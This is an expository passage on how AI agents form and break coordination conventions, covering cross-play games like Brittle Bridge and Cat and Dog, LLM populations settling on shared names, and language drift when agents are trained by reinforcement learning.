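In Brittle Bridge, two players start on the same side of a bridge five squares long. If both are on the bridge for more than one turn in a row, it collapses and the team loses 1,000 points. Otherwise the team loses one point per turn until both are across.

Grok 4.1 Fast wrote a program with fixed roles. Player 0 walks straight across the bridge, while player 1 waits until player 0 has reached the fourth square and then follows. They are on the bridge together for only one turn. GPT-5.2's program has no fixed roles. Neither player steps onto the bridge while the other is on it, and if both step on together, they back off at random until one goes first.

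Each plan works when paired with a copy of itself, but Hayler and colleagues describe the two as incompatible. If Grok's program plays the leader and GPT's plays the other role, both may step onto the bridge on the first turn. Grok's leader then keeps walking because it is written for a partner that waits, so the bridge survives only if GPT's player happens to step back at once.

The clash doesn't necessarily make the bridge collapse every time. GPT-5.2's programs averaged −24.48 with other models' programs, so the bridge can't have collapsed in more than about 2% of those games. Grok's programs averaged −9.00 in self-play and −172.53 with other models' programs. Fixed roles are riskier because another program may make player 1 the leader, in which case two leaders would walk onto the bridge together and neither would turn back.

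### Playing with a copy, and thinking for longer

Unlike a self-play agent, a language model that chooses its actions as it plays may not do well even with its own copy. As a text agent in Cat and Dog, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 points when paired with itself, and 53% of its games ended with zero points or less. It turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so its partner could not use the light to work out which animal it was.

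The researchers then told text agents that the partner was an identical copy, which should have helped if a model had a stable idea of the natural code. Instead, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in only about 5% of cases, down from about 75%, and turned on the light in all the others. The models behaved as though they shared a code with their copies, although they had none.

More capable models were not consistently better. Two small ones, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the wall, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking always used the light. More reasoning made GPT-5 mini worse, because it became more likely to assume that its partner shared its code. With newer models the effect was the opposite but uneven:

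| Model | Removes the wall, low reasoning effort | Removes the wall, high reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 11% |

Adding a few lines of general advice to every agent's prompt worked much better. Hayler and colleagues call this advice a "coordination-friendly definition" and propose that developers agree on one. Their version tells agents to avoid any signal that an equivalent one could replace and any roles that the players could swap. With it, all 16 pairings of four models scored exactly 5 in every game of Cat and Dog. Like Other-Play, this approach requires developers to agree on a principle, but not on a particular code.

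The same advice can remove conventions that were working. In Ad-Hoc Conventions, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.80 without the advice when it played as a text agent with a copy of itself, because the players could establish a code during the game. With the advice, it played safe in every round and scored 50. In the version of Tiny Hanabi with two equal codes, the advice lowered the average score for different models' programs from 9.53 to 7.10.

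The clearest sign that training does not fix these conventions is that a few sentences of instruction can change the result so much, whereas no instruction could make a SAD agent in Hanabi give up its private code.

### Populations that settle on a name

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied how a convention spreads when models meet many partners. In the main experiment, 24 copies of one language model met in random pairs. Each agent chose one of ten letters as a "name", and both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt listed the agent's last five encounters but did not mention a wider group.

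Populations of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each agreed on a single letter within 15 rounds of play across the population. Llama 2, the oldest of the four models tested, took longer. Agents also reached agreement in groups of up to 200 and with all 26 letters to choose from.

The winning letter was not random. To find out why, Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to Q or M. None of the models had a statistically clear preference before its first encounter, yet the populations mostly settled on M:

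| Model | Runs that settled on M | Runs that settled on Q |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 40 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 40 | 0 |
| Llama 2 | 36 | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 14 |

The bias came from how agents reacted to their experience. After one encounter, Llama 3.1 nearly always repeated a letter that had matched and switched from one that hadn't. After two, it treated the letters differently. An agent that had failed with M and then Q chose M 85% of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then M chose Q only 45% of the time. By the third encounter, 56% of choices were M, and each agent's preference for M gave its partners more reason to choose it too.

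Ashery and colleagues present this collective bias as a risk because tests of single agents would miss it, but it can help separate groups coordinate. Any two of the Llama 3 populations would have agreed every time, compared with only half the time for separate runs of the robots' game. If Claude's shares are typical, two Claude populations would agree about 55% of the time, barely more than by chance. The bias may not help populations of different models coordinate, because the models favoured different letters when they had ten to choose from.

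The researchers also tested how firmly a population holds its convention. They started with every agent agreed on one letter, then added agents that always used the other letter.

| Model | Population | Agents needed to overturn M | Agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
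| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any outside pressure. Similar experiments with people found a threshold of about 25%, but language models evidently have no single threshold.

These agents could abandon a convention because each remembered its last few encounters and made a new choice each time. A Llama agent that moved to a group using a different letter would probably switch to that letter after a few failures. A self-play agent that met an unfamiliar partner would usually have no such way to adapt.

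### When reward pulls words away from their meaning

Training language agents with each other raises a different problem, which researchers call language drift. The agents start with ordinary English, but their reward depends only on whether they complete the task. If both gradually start saying "ball" when they mean a hat, they can still complete the task and earn the full reward. But if a person joins them and they ask for the "ball" when they want the hat, the person will hand over the wrong item.

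Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained agents to bargain over books, hats and balls. Each agent valued the items differently and couldn't see the other's values. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 human negotiations, then improved through reinforcement learning. When both agents learned through reinforcement, their messages diverged from human language. The researchers therefore kept one agent fixed as a model of human negotiators and trained only the other, adding one round of imitation after every four reinforcement updates.

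They then tested the agents with the imitation partner and with people. In the table, "lookahead" means that an agent simulated the rest of the conversation before choosing what to say. Failed negotiations count as 0, and the maximum score is 10.

| Agent | Score with imitation partner | Deals reached | Score with people | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.4 | 87.9% | 4.7 | 76.5% |
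| Imitation with lookahead | 7.3 | 92.9% | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 89.9% | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Reinforcement learning with lookahead | 8.3 | 94.4% | 4.6 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning raised the score with the training partner from 5.4 to 7.1 but lowered the score with people from 4.7 to 4.3. As in Hanabi, a high score with the training partner did not reliably predict a high score with other partners.

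Drift may not be the main cause, however. When the trained agent reached a deal with a person, it earned slightly more than the imitation agent (6.4 points compared with 6.2). It lost points because fewer of its negotiations ended in a deal, and people may have rejected its harder bargaining. The trained agent had also become slightly worse at predicting human messages, but Lewis and colleagues point out that this could reflect a change in strategy as well as in language.

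Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, studied drift by treating translation as a communication game. They got the best results by combining two constraints. One rewards messages to which an English language model assigns high probability, and the other ties the messages to images. The first doesn't ensure that a message has the right meaning, since "I want the ball" is good English even when the speaker wants a hat.

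Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, left more of the wording to a general language model. The model proposes several messages, and the agents learn from the task which one to pick. In a game about identifying images, agents using this method communicated with people better than agents using the alternatives tested. Another approach is iterated learning, in which new agents repeatedly learn the language from earlier ones. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication*, a 2023 review, describes it as a way to limit drift.

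All these methods keep agents close to ordinary usage, much as the penalty for straying from human play did in Diplomacy. They can help only where ordinary usage settles the choice. English determines what "ball" means but not whether a lit bulb means cat or dog, so agents from two training runs could both use perfect English and still end up with opposite codes for the light.

The direct test would be to train one language model with copies of itself in several separate runs, then pair models from different runs. Lewis and colleagues trained against a fixed partner, and neither Ashery and colleagues nor Hayler and colleagues trained their models at all. Hayler and colleagues leave combining zero-shot methods with reinforcement learning to future work. Their cross-play scores therefore measure how well models guess each other's choices, and don't show how far the scores would fall after models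 had trained together.
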